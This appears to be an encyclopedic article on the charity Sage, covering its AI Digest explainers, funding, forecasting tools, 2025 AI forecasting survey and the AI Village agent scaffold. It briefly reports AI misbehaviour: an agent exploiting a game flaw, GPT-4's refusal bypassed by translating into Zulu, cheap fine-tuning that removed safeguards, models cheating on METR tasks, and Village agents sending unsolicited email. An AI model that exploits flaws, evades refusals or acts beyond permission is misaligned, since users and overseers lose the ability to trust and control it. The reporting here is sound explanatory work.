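# Sage: AI Digest, the AI Village and forecasting tools

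## Sage's history, funding and AI explainers

Sage is a small American charity that builds tools to help people make sense of the future. It makes forecasting software, mainly Fatebook, for recording predictions, and Quantified Intuitions, for practising them. It also runs AI Digest, a website that explains what artificial intelligence can do by letting visitors try it or watch it at work. Since April 2025 AI Digest has also run the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue assigned goals. The donation platform Every.org lists the charity under its legal name, *Sage Future*, with an address in Dover, Delaware, and 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities.

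An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which take in text and produce text. ChatGPT is a chat interface to one. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and set to work towards a goal. For example, an agent can try to book a train ticket for a user, while a chatbot can explain how to book one. The agent chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action until it finishes or runs out of time.

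### From forecasting to AI

Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded Sage in 2022, with Ho as its engineer and Yagudin as a part-time adviser. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November, funded it. The founders first planned a forecasting platform with a paid team of forecasters, who would answer questions useful to researchers working on important problems. They built a decent test version of the platform, but the forecasting went less well because the disagreements that matter in AI governance were hard to turn into questions that would later have clear answers, and good forecasters had little time to spare. The founders then turned to apps that train people to put numbers on their beliefs. These were intended for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most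 good. An early profile on the forum LessWrong reflects that audience, describing Sage Future as "helping impactful communities figure out what's true".

AI Digest started in October 2023 and was for a much wider public. Yagudin developed the initial idea, and Adam Binksmith (also known as Adam Binks) has led the site. Binksmith had been a researcher at Clearer Thinking, then a doctoral student in human-computer interaction at the University of St Andrews, where he worked on mapping tools for forecasting and thinking. He left the PhD to work on Sage, became its director, and also ran the forecasting projects until about January 2025. By June 2025 the founders had become advisers and the AI Digest team had three members: Binksmith; Zak Miller, a former philosophy professor who builds explainers and leads the Village; and Shoshannah Tekofsky, a data scientist who writes and handles outreach.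 An outside firm, Good Structures, supported operations.

Forecasting remained part of the work after the change of subject. AI Digest says its staff first forecast which AI capabilities will matter most over the coming months and years. They then study those capabilities, with outside researchers and through their own experiments, before building something for the public.

In a 2025 fundraising appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects publicly, AI Digest set out four principles for what it builds. Viscerality means showing instead of telling, if possible by letting readers handle a model's actual output. Informativeness means leaving readers with accurate beliefs that generalise, so that they predict AI and its effects better than before. Importance means choosing capabilities likely to shape how advanced AI affects the world, such as deception, acting independently or speeding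 up AI research. Immediacy means providing as much value as possible up front and being brief. Immediacy can conflict with informativeness, because a short page that opens with a striking number tends to put the qualifications that make the number informative further down or omit them.

### "How fast is AI improving?"

AI Digest's most popular explainer as of mid-2025 was one of its earliest, *How fast is AI improving?* (2023). It presents an argument in steps, most of which are interactive. It opens with four OpenAI models attempting the same question, from oldest to newest. GPT-2 (2019, about $4,600 to train), GPT-3 (2020, about $690,000) and GPT-3.5 (2022) get it wrong, and GPT-4 (2023, about $50 million) gets it right.

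The explainer then makes its general claim that spending on training the most capable systems had tripled each year since 2009, and that benchmark scores had risen with it. Benchmarks are standard tests of hundreds or thousands of questions. The reader picks a category of benchmark, such as school science questions, and compares the models' results.

Some skills, however, arrive in jumps even while overall scores rise smoothly. The evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley organised. In 2021 the contestants predicted that the best score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, would reach 13% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The real figures were 50% and 70%. The forecasters did better the following year. The lesson drawn is that people can foresee that models will improve, but not how much they will improve at a particular task.

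The explainer then turns to danger, citing RAND researchers who had found that models could offer guidance useful for planning a biological attack, and a projection by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that within two to three years models might help with every step of one. Next it shows a model taking actions, using a simple agent the staff had set up on GPT-4. The staff prompted the model to write each action in a fixed format, and a small program looked for that format, ran any command it contained and passed the output back as the next message. Software that supplies a model's prompt and tools and carries out its actions is called a scaffold. The agent downloaded the code of a rock-paper-scissors game, found a flaw and exploited it to win every round.

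The staff admit on the page that they picked this run because it succeeded, and that agents at the time were unreliable. A single chosen success shows that a behaviour can happen, but not how often. Any project that emphasises demonstration over explanation has this problem, and the honest remedy is to disclose it plainly next to the demonstration, as the staff do here.

The last steps are about control. GPT-4 refused to explain how to make a transmissible virus until researchers translated the request into Zulu. Others spent $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 (training it further) on ten chosen examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 87%. The page closes with regulation and safety research as the responses. More than half of the page covers dangers and remedies, which goes somewhat further than the site's stated aim of presenting the facts and letting readers draw their own conclusions.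 Its evidence stops at GPT-4, but in 2025 the team planned an overhaul that would let the page keep up with new models.

### The explainer on time horizons

In 2023 the staff could say little about agents except that they often failed. AI Digest's later explainer *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, last updated in March 2026, presents figures from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. The title refers to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

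The first screen compares ChatGPT in 2022, which could do coding tasks that take a person 30 seconds, with current agents, which can do tasks that take a person over fourteen hours. Further down, a curve shows task length doubling every seven months, followed by an explanation of the method. METR gave the best agents from 2019 to 2026 about 230 tasks, mostly in coding, and compared the agents' success with the time human professionals need. Agents failed more often on longer tasks, and length accounted for most of the variation in success (an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

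The quantity on the curve is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. For most tasks METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each agent's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the agent's 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

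p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h this gives one half. The 80% horizon on the same curve is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter, and it is always shorter than h.

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons is easy to underestimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The explainer's opening line about fourteen hours omits that the agent fails half the time, and the 50% success rate appears several screens later. The fourteen-hour figure matches METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, which METR lowered to 12 after correcting a modelling mistake on March 3.

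The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, but readers also tend to take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR (2026) addressed this misreading in a note on the measure's limits. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do a day of anyone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an employee who knows it.

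The explainer extrapolates from the seven-month trend that agents would reach tasks of one working day in 2027, one working week in 2028 and one working month in 2029. By the page's own figures, agents had already passed the first milestone, since fourteen hours is well over a working day. The explainer also gives a faster trend, a doubling every four months over 2024 and 2025, which would bring month-long tasks in 2027, but it cautions that an estimate from so short a period is less robust. It adds that growth might be faster than exponential, because going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-week to two-week tasks, and because better agents may help build their successors.

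Evidence from 2026 favoured the faster trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR recounted a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

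By then the measure was running short of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even its enlarged set "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, as only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long. Cheating by models added to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 if it left them out and more than 270 if it counted them as successes, and that it endorsed none of the three.

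Statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That weakens any reading of the curve as steady progress in ability. The estimated doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed far more. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47%. The evidence therefore better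 supports an explainer that emphasizes the doubling time over the horizon lengths.

METR published a new round of measurements on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The explainer's March text mainly covers coding, so someone who reads only that text learns about the area where AI has advanced fastest.

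### How explainers are meant to change anything

Sage's theory of change is to influence public opinion, with the ultimate aim of improving decisions by policymakers and the companies building advanced AI. In the 2025 appeal, AI Digest named its audience as educated people interested in AI, together with policy professionals in government and think tanks. The team gives policymakers and AI companies some extra weight but does not design mainly for either. Policy was not the team's expertise, and advisers had suggested that a broader audience would do more good in the long run.

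The team hoped mainly to influence governments, above all the US government, through informed readers, journalists and experts. Explainers could also reach governments directly, because if many interested people read one, some of them will be officials. The team also hoped to influence AI companies through their staff and the people around them, but was less excited about this. It expected to change its approach mainly if it hired someone with policy experience, ideally in Washington.

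The team's longer-term aim is to be a trusted and widely followed source during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and so their own improvement. Building an audience takes years, and the explosion, if it comes, may not allow that much time, so reaching readers in 2025 is partly preparation for it. This plan depends on the site's reputation for accuracy, so the small difference between fourteen hours and twelve matters more than it otherwise would.

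### Money

In the year before the 2025 appeal, nearly all of Sage's known income came from Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker. It gave $550,000 for AI Digest and another $550,000 for the forecasting tools. It also paid Sage to write questions about AI progress in 2025, under a contract that Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions* lists at $7,275. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a speculation grant of $10,000 but nothing in its main round.

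The appeal covered the twelve months from May 2025 and offered donors three sizes of organisation.

| Scenario | Budget | Full-time posts | Marketing | Running AI models | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8M | 2.75 | $10k | $50k | A new explainer or demo every 1.5 to 2 months |
| Growth | $1.5M | 4.75 | $50k | $70k | One or two major releases a month |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3M | 6.75 | $100k | $90k | Regular releases, and a team ready to cover an intelligence explosion |

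Running the Village around the clock would have cost another $500,000 a year. At the end of May 2025, Sage had enough money to last until about February 2026, less than the one-year reserve it wanted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a further $20,000, and the Foresight Institute expected to give $100,000 for the Village. Open Philanthropy's grant investigator had tentatively indicated support at the Continuation level or $100,000 to $200,000 below it. Together, these would have left a gap of at most $80,000 for Continuation and $580,000 to $780,000 for Growth, the scenario the team strongly preferred.

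Individual donors then provided about $207,000, a quarter of the Continuation budget. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave $100,000 directly. Joel Becker recommended $71,700 in three instalments from a budget that Manifund had given him to distribute, and wanted it to go to the Village. Erik Jenner gave $25,000 and Thomas Larsen $10,000. Kokotajlo advises the Village and wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Lifland and others, and Becker disclosed a friendship with Lifland and Yagudin. Gifts from donors with such close ties to the project are good evidence that people who knew the team trusted it, but weaker evidence of demand from anyone else.

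AI Digest was still publishing well after February 2026, including a round-up of July's events in the Village. By November it was offering its own grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who would analyse the Village's data and write up their findings.

### Readers, and how Sage counts them

In June 2025 the mailing list had about 15,000 subscribers. Posts on Twitter had drawn 1.6 million impressions in twelve months, most of them after the Village and the time-horizon explainer came out, and the account had grown from about 800 followers to 3,800 in about ten weeks. Posts on Reddit had about a million views, though the team thought influential readers were much rarer there. By late 2026 the home page listed Oxford University, MIT, OpenAI, the US Department of Energy and Britain's technology ministry among the places where its readers work, but did not give the number at each.

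The team puts more weight on particular uses. The UK civil service included *How fast is AI improving?* and a demonstration of agents in its training materials on frontier AI. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, used the site's material in its courses, as did Kira in its bootcamps for EU policymakers. Congressional staffers saw a video of the Village at a panel on agents. Noam Brown, an AI researcher, used a screenshot of the 2023 explainer in a conference talk.

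AI Digest collects such anecdotes and weights them by importance, because the site is free and open to all but the readers it most wants to reach are few. The appeal gives an invented example in which a White House aide uses one of the site's figures in conversation and a senior official later decides something differently. The aide's visit would be one among many thousands in the page-view count. A team that chased page views would drift towards whatever is popular, so Sage actively looks for anecdotes and treats general reach and endorsements as secondary signals. It called its thinking on this early and uncertain.

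The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but anecdotes can also mislead. Sage expects never to hear about the most important uses of its work, so the collection could badly understate its influence. It could also overstate that influence, because people who liked an explainer are more likely to write in than people who were misled or unaffected by it. Some of the anecdotes are not public, so outsiders can't check them. Even a well-documented case such as the civil service training shows only that an official chose the material. It doesn't show whether the trainees then judged AI more accurately, or whether they would have learned the same from another source. Sage could test whether an explainer improves readers' judgment by asking them for forecasts before and after reading it, then scoring both sets once the answers are known.

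## Forecasting tools and the AI forecasting survey

Sage's forecasting tools and its yearly AI survey both ask people to put numbers on their beliefs and check them later. Sage explained why in September 2022, when it announced its training site in *Quantified Intuitions*. Many people in effective altruism still preferred words such as "likely" and "plausible", which readers can interpret differently. A figure such as 80% is clearer, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known.

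### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated person gives 70% to each of 20 claims, about 14 turn out true. Someone who gets only 10 right is probably overconfident. But with only 20 claims, even a perfectly calibrated person would get fewer than 12 or more than 16 right about one time in five, so a useful track record needs a lot of predictions.

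The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

The score also rewards honesty. A person who believes the probability is *p* but states *q* should expect a score of

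p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. An honest, calibrated forecaster expects p(1 − p), or 0.16 for a forecast of 80%. Calibration alone is not enough for a good score. Someone who knows that half the claims on a list are true, and gives every one of them 50%, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the true claims from the false.

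### Quantified Intuitions and the Estimation Game

The calibration game on Quantified Intuitions uses trivia questions, which at first were mostly about numbers that matter to effective altruists. Players answer each question with a range that they think contains the true answer, at a given confidence level, and get quick feedback. Sage later split the questions into decks and added one on how the world has changed over 200 years. It also made an add-on for Anki, a flashcard program. In a comment on LessWrong, *Sage Future* said that the add-on randomly sets the confidence level for the range at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%, so that over time users can see how well calibrated they are.

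Ranges are harder to score than yes-or-no forecasts because a good rule has to penalise width as well as misses. If it counted only hits, a player could win by always answering "between zero and a trillion". The launch post gives no formula for the game's points. One published approach, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), proposes two rules for ranges, "Distance" and "Order of magnitude". It allows for sometimes giving up properness in exchange for a score that users find intuitive.

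In the site's other game, *The Estimation Game*, players make Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of an unknown quantity built from simpler quantities they can guess. Sage announced it in February 2023 as a monthly round, open for a week, that people could play alone or with friends. They could work in their heads, on paper or in modelling software. A July round, which Binksmith announced under the name Binks, had ten questions on big-picture history.

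One player objected that a question about how many ZIP codes in California are prime numbers favoured Americans. A player might start from the state's population of about 39 million and guess that a ZIP code covers 20,000 people, which gives about 1,950 codes. Near a number *n*, roughly one whole number in ln *n* is prime. Californian codes are five-digit numbers around 93,000, so about one in 11.4 should be prime, or about 170 in total. If the true figure is anywhere from 10,000 to 40,000 people per code, the answer could be between 85 and 340. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the guess about people per code, so that is the part worth improving. The player's objection was fair, because someone who doesn't know how many digits a ZIP code has can't estimate what share of them are prime.

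Sage designed the game to work as a ready-made event for local groups, with resources for organisers. It tried the format with groups in London and planned custom versions for effective altruism conferences, starting with EAGx Nordics.

### Pastcasting

Trivia only exercises the skill of judging one's own confidence. As Sage acknowledged in *Introducing Pastcasting*, it gives no practice in finding base rates, extrapolating trends or deciding which news reports to trust. Forecasting platforms give that practice, but users may wait months or years for a result. Pastcasting avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. The user sees a question as it stood on a past date, researches it, enters a probability and gets the result at once. Groups can play the same questions together.

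The score compares the user's forecast with the crowd's at that date. It is the logarithm of the probability the user gave to what happened, minus the logarithm of the crowd's probability, so a user who copies the crowd scores zero. With a crowd forecast of 60% and a user forecast of 80%, the user gains 0.29 if the event happened and loses 0.69 if it did not, using natural logarithms.

The exercise works only if the user does not know the answer. Users can press a button to skip questions whose outcome they remember, and Sage planned to show widely known ones less often. Partial memories are harder to deal with. One user remembered that certain events had happened but not that they happened after the question's deadline, so their starting estimates were "wrong in strange ways". The same user found the tool hard to use and wasn't sure it taught more than ordinary forecasting did.

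Searching the web could also reveal the answer, so Pastcasting has its own search engine, Vantage Search. It first returns results from a search service limited to pages dated before the vantage point. It then looks for copies of those pages in the Internet Archive, in case they have changed since. The second step is much slower, and some users skip it.

Search engines' date filters often let later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, fetching about 100 pages for each. With Google's filter, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and at least one directly revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date. Others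 had added new links beside an old text. A 2016 article about North Korea, for example, carried a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023. When a language model forecast 93 of the questions, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly.

The audit did not cover Pastcasting's own search service, and a person who opens five pages is less likely to come across a leak than a program that reads a hundred. But the fast results depend on the same kind of filter. Using archived copies of pages should exclude later edits and sidebars, although El Lahib and colleagues did not test this. Developers of AI forecasters have gone further and used a frozen copy of the web. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which AI agents used one to pastcast 1,907 questions.

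### Fatebook

Fatebook is for questions that are still open, including private ones that no public site would host. The user writes a prediction, gives it a probability and later gets a reminder to resolve it as yes, no or ambiguous. Fatebook then computes a Brier score and charts the user's calibration. Sage's developer, posting on LessWrong as adam b, later added separate track records for questions with particular tags and a way to import old forecasts from a spreadsheet. *Forecast your 2024 with Fatebook* introduced shared pages where a team can list its predictions for the year.

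Most of Sage's additions to Fatebook were meant to let people use it where they already work. In the chat program Slack, a user types a command in a channel to post a question, everyone there can add a forecast, and everyone gets a score when the author resolves the question. *Fatebook for Slack* explains that only the team can see these forecasts by default. Beeminder, which makes a goal-tracking app, used the Slack version to ask whether a feature it released as a test would eventually go to all users. A low probability would have been a reason not to build it. Fatebook also has a version for Discord, another chat program, and an extension for the Chrome browser. In an example from *Fatebook for Chrome*, someone writing a report on AI presses three keys, types "The most capable LLM in 2026 will be made by OpenAI (80%)" and embeds the forecast in the document.

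Fatebook has some committed users, but it isn't clear that it has many. One reader of *Introducing Fatebook* called it a "game changer" for working predictions into decisions and donated $1,000, but complained that predictions take up too much space in Slack. A commenter on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* used Fatebook to poll METR staff. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the longest time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% for 32 hours. The Chrome store page, *Fatebook for Chrome*, lists 280 users and ten ratings averaging five stars. The user count excludes people who use Fatebook only through its website, Slack or Discord.

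The extension's latest version is dated September 27, 2025 on its store page. There is little evidence of new development in 2026, and Binksmith stopped running the forecasting projects around the start of 2025. In a Manifund funding appeal for the tools, Sage had planned to add questions about quantities and dates and to improve support for organisations. It listed failing to grow, both in general and among the teams it most wanted to reach, as one of the most likely ways the project could fail.

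### Whether practice improves real forecasts

The available evidence suggests that practice may reduce overconfidence. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* used records from Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older site for logging predictions, to compare people with different amounts of practice. Overconfidence was very common among newer or less dedicated forecasters. Practice may explain the difference, but people who forecast badly may also give up sooner, which would produce the same pattern. To separate the two effects, Sage would have to randomly assign some people to use its tools and then score everyone on the same new questions. In its Manifund appeal, Sage also listed the risk of finding no evidence for the uncertain parts of its theory of change.

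People who improve at the games may not get better at predicting things they care about. In *Calibration Practice*, a LessWrong user reported that trivia games were fine but did not capture what making such predictions feels like. The post now points readers to Pastcasting, which comes closer. Fatebook removes the difference because users make predictions on their own questions.

That freedom makes Fatebook scores easy to inflate. A user who predicts at 99% that the sun will rise gets a nearly perfect Brier score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the usual solution of comparing forecasters only with each other on the same questions. Pastcasting does this by scoring users against the crowd, and a team using Fatebook in Slack can compare its members. A person using Fatebook alone can compare their score with p(1 − p), the score a calibrated forecaster would expect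 on a forecast with probability p. This would show that the sunrise forecasts are little evidence of skill, but not how the person would do on harder questions.

Fatebook's users also decide for themselves whether their predictions came true. They can be lenient, call an awkward case ambiguous or never resolve it, so a good personal record on Fatebook is weak evidence of skill to anyone else. This matters less for private practice, where nobody else relies on the score, and for teams, where colleagues will notice if someone resolves a shared question wrongly. In both cases, it helps to write down in advance what would count as a yes.

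### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

AI Digest's survey avoids both problems, because everyone answers the same questions and one person resolves them. AI Digest ran it with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. All questions were optional.

Most of the survey's respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would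 lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

The table compares the median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. It uses the corrected OSWorld result rather than the 66.3% that Epoch AI first reported.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
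| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% likely | Yes | Right side of 50% |
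| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% likely | Yes | Wrong side of 50% |
| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on persuasion risk | Medium | 40% likely | No result | OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on autonomy risk | Low | 65% likely | Yes | Right side of 50% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 47% too low |
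| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Three times too high |

The best of the benchmark forecasts was accurate partly by luck. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the final result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterward. Pooling the two groups happened to give almost exactly the right answer.

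Some of the misses were partly due to problems with the survey. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The OSWorld team changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score was not for quite the same test. The organisers based the RE-Bench outcome on five of its seven tasks and on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although other new models might have scored higher.

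Respondents did less well on risk. Their median probabilities for the three risk questions with results have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and one depended on a judgment call. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question on chemical and biological weapons unresolved because OpenAI had changed its risk categories. The final scoring counts it as a yes. Respondents had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard.

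The largest error was in the revenue forecast, which was too low even though these respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure explains about two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a single year, while many respondents were extrapolating from growth of two or three times.

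Respondents could also give an 80% range for each numerical answer, so the survey also tested their calibration. Epoch AI's counts add up to 906 ranges, and about 77% of them contained the outcome, very close to the ideal 80%. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. The ranges covered only seven outcomes, so the result could easily have been much better or worse in another year.

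The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. It suggests that, naively, AI is roughly on track for 2030. The survey gives little support for that inference, because short-term accuracy on benchmarks did not favour either later or earlier dates. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39).

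Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and so stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Cotra finished third. Three AI Futures Project staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

### The 2026 round

The second survey closed on January 25, 2026. Like the first, it covered benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. It also asked about uplift, meaning how much AI helps people do their work. Its questions resolve on December 31, 2026, so nobody can score them yet. As of late 2026, AI Digest's updates listed no results from this survey.

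Two of the questions also appear on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* concerns a scale that combines 37 benchmarks. The rules exclude systems that cost more to run than paying people to do the same work. They also exclude keeping the best of a model's many attempts when people have no such advantage. Traders thought a score between 170 and 175 most likely, at 28%. In *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, they gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months. Survey respondents may have answered differently from the people who chose to bet.

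Other forecasts from the same period have already turned out too cautious, including Cotra's for time horizons. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra also reconsidered a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and found the case more ambiguous than it had first seemed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI the most, but AI experts had also expected slower progress than occurred. Survey respondents who extended the trends of 2025 have probably guessed too low as well, at least on capabilities.

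## How the AI Village works and what its agents have done

AI Digest set up the AI Village to see what agents do when they have a vague goal, open access to the internet and days or weeks to work. Anyone can watch the agents on the Village's website, which also shows their chat messages, their memories and the reasoning they write before acting.

The idea for the AI Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming it all. AI Digest began with four agents on April 1, 2025. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, two ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Unlike the agents Kokotajlo had proposed, these four shared one goal and a group chat for working on it. Kokotajlo still wanted something much larger. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, his wild guess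 was that funders of AI safety should be spending about $4 million a year on it.

### How an agent acts

The agents run on the same models that people use in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their scaffold works like the one behind the agent that cheated at rock-paper-scissors, but has many more tools. Binksmith describes the scaffold as a loop in *How the AI Village works* (2026).

1. The Village's server sends the model a prompt. It contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, the current goal, the agent's memory, recent messages from the group chat, and the agent's own latest actions with the thoughts that went with them.
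2. The model replies in a set format that picks one tool, for example to click at certain coordinates, type some text, run a command or post in the chat.
3. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer.
4. The server takes a screenshot, adds it to a new prompt and sends that to the model, which picks its next action.

Posting one message on a social network might take several passes, because the agent has to find the text box, click on it, type and click again to publish. If the agent misplaces a click, it has to notice from the next screenshot that nothing happened and use another pass to try again.

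Each agent has its own Linux computer and can install any software on it. It also gets a Google account, which lets it sign in to many other websites, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The agents keep their projects on GitHub and can publish websites from it. They need the staff's permission to contact strangers, a rule AI Digest added after some bad experiences with unsolicited email.

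The scaffold is nearly the same for every model. Google's Gemini agents kept using two tools in one reply and clicking on buttons without first looking up their position, so they get an extra reminder about each. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cannot process images, so it works entirely through typed commands and sometimes asks another agent to do a task that needs a mouse.

A poor scaffold could make a good model look incompetent. To check for this, the staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over four months they noticed no major difference between the two copies. This suggests that the usual scaffold is unlikely to be a severe handicap, at least for this model, but the staff relied on impressions and could easily have missed a moderate one. Binksmith also acknowledges that scaffolds designed for one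 kind of task would do better at it. Some scaffolds for playing Pokémon, for instance, include tools that spare the model from interpreting the screen. AI Digest prefers a general scaffold because it suits almost any goal, and because a specialised one makes it hard to tell how much of the work the programmer did.

### Memory

A language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so an agent's only record of its past is what the prompt includes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hours of clicks and messages would fill it. So after every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to consolidate its memory. The agent writes a note of everything worth keeping from the current session, the server adds the note to the end of the agent's existing memory, and a new session begins with the recent history cleared.

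When an agent's accumulated notes make its memory too long, the agent has to rewrite it in a shorter form. The staff ask the agent to keep as much as it can, and the scaffold rejects drastic cuts so that the agent can't erase most of its memory at once. The memory carries over from goal to goal, and agents that leave the Village can return later with theirs intact.

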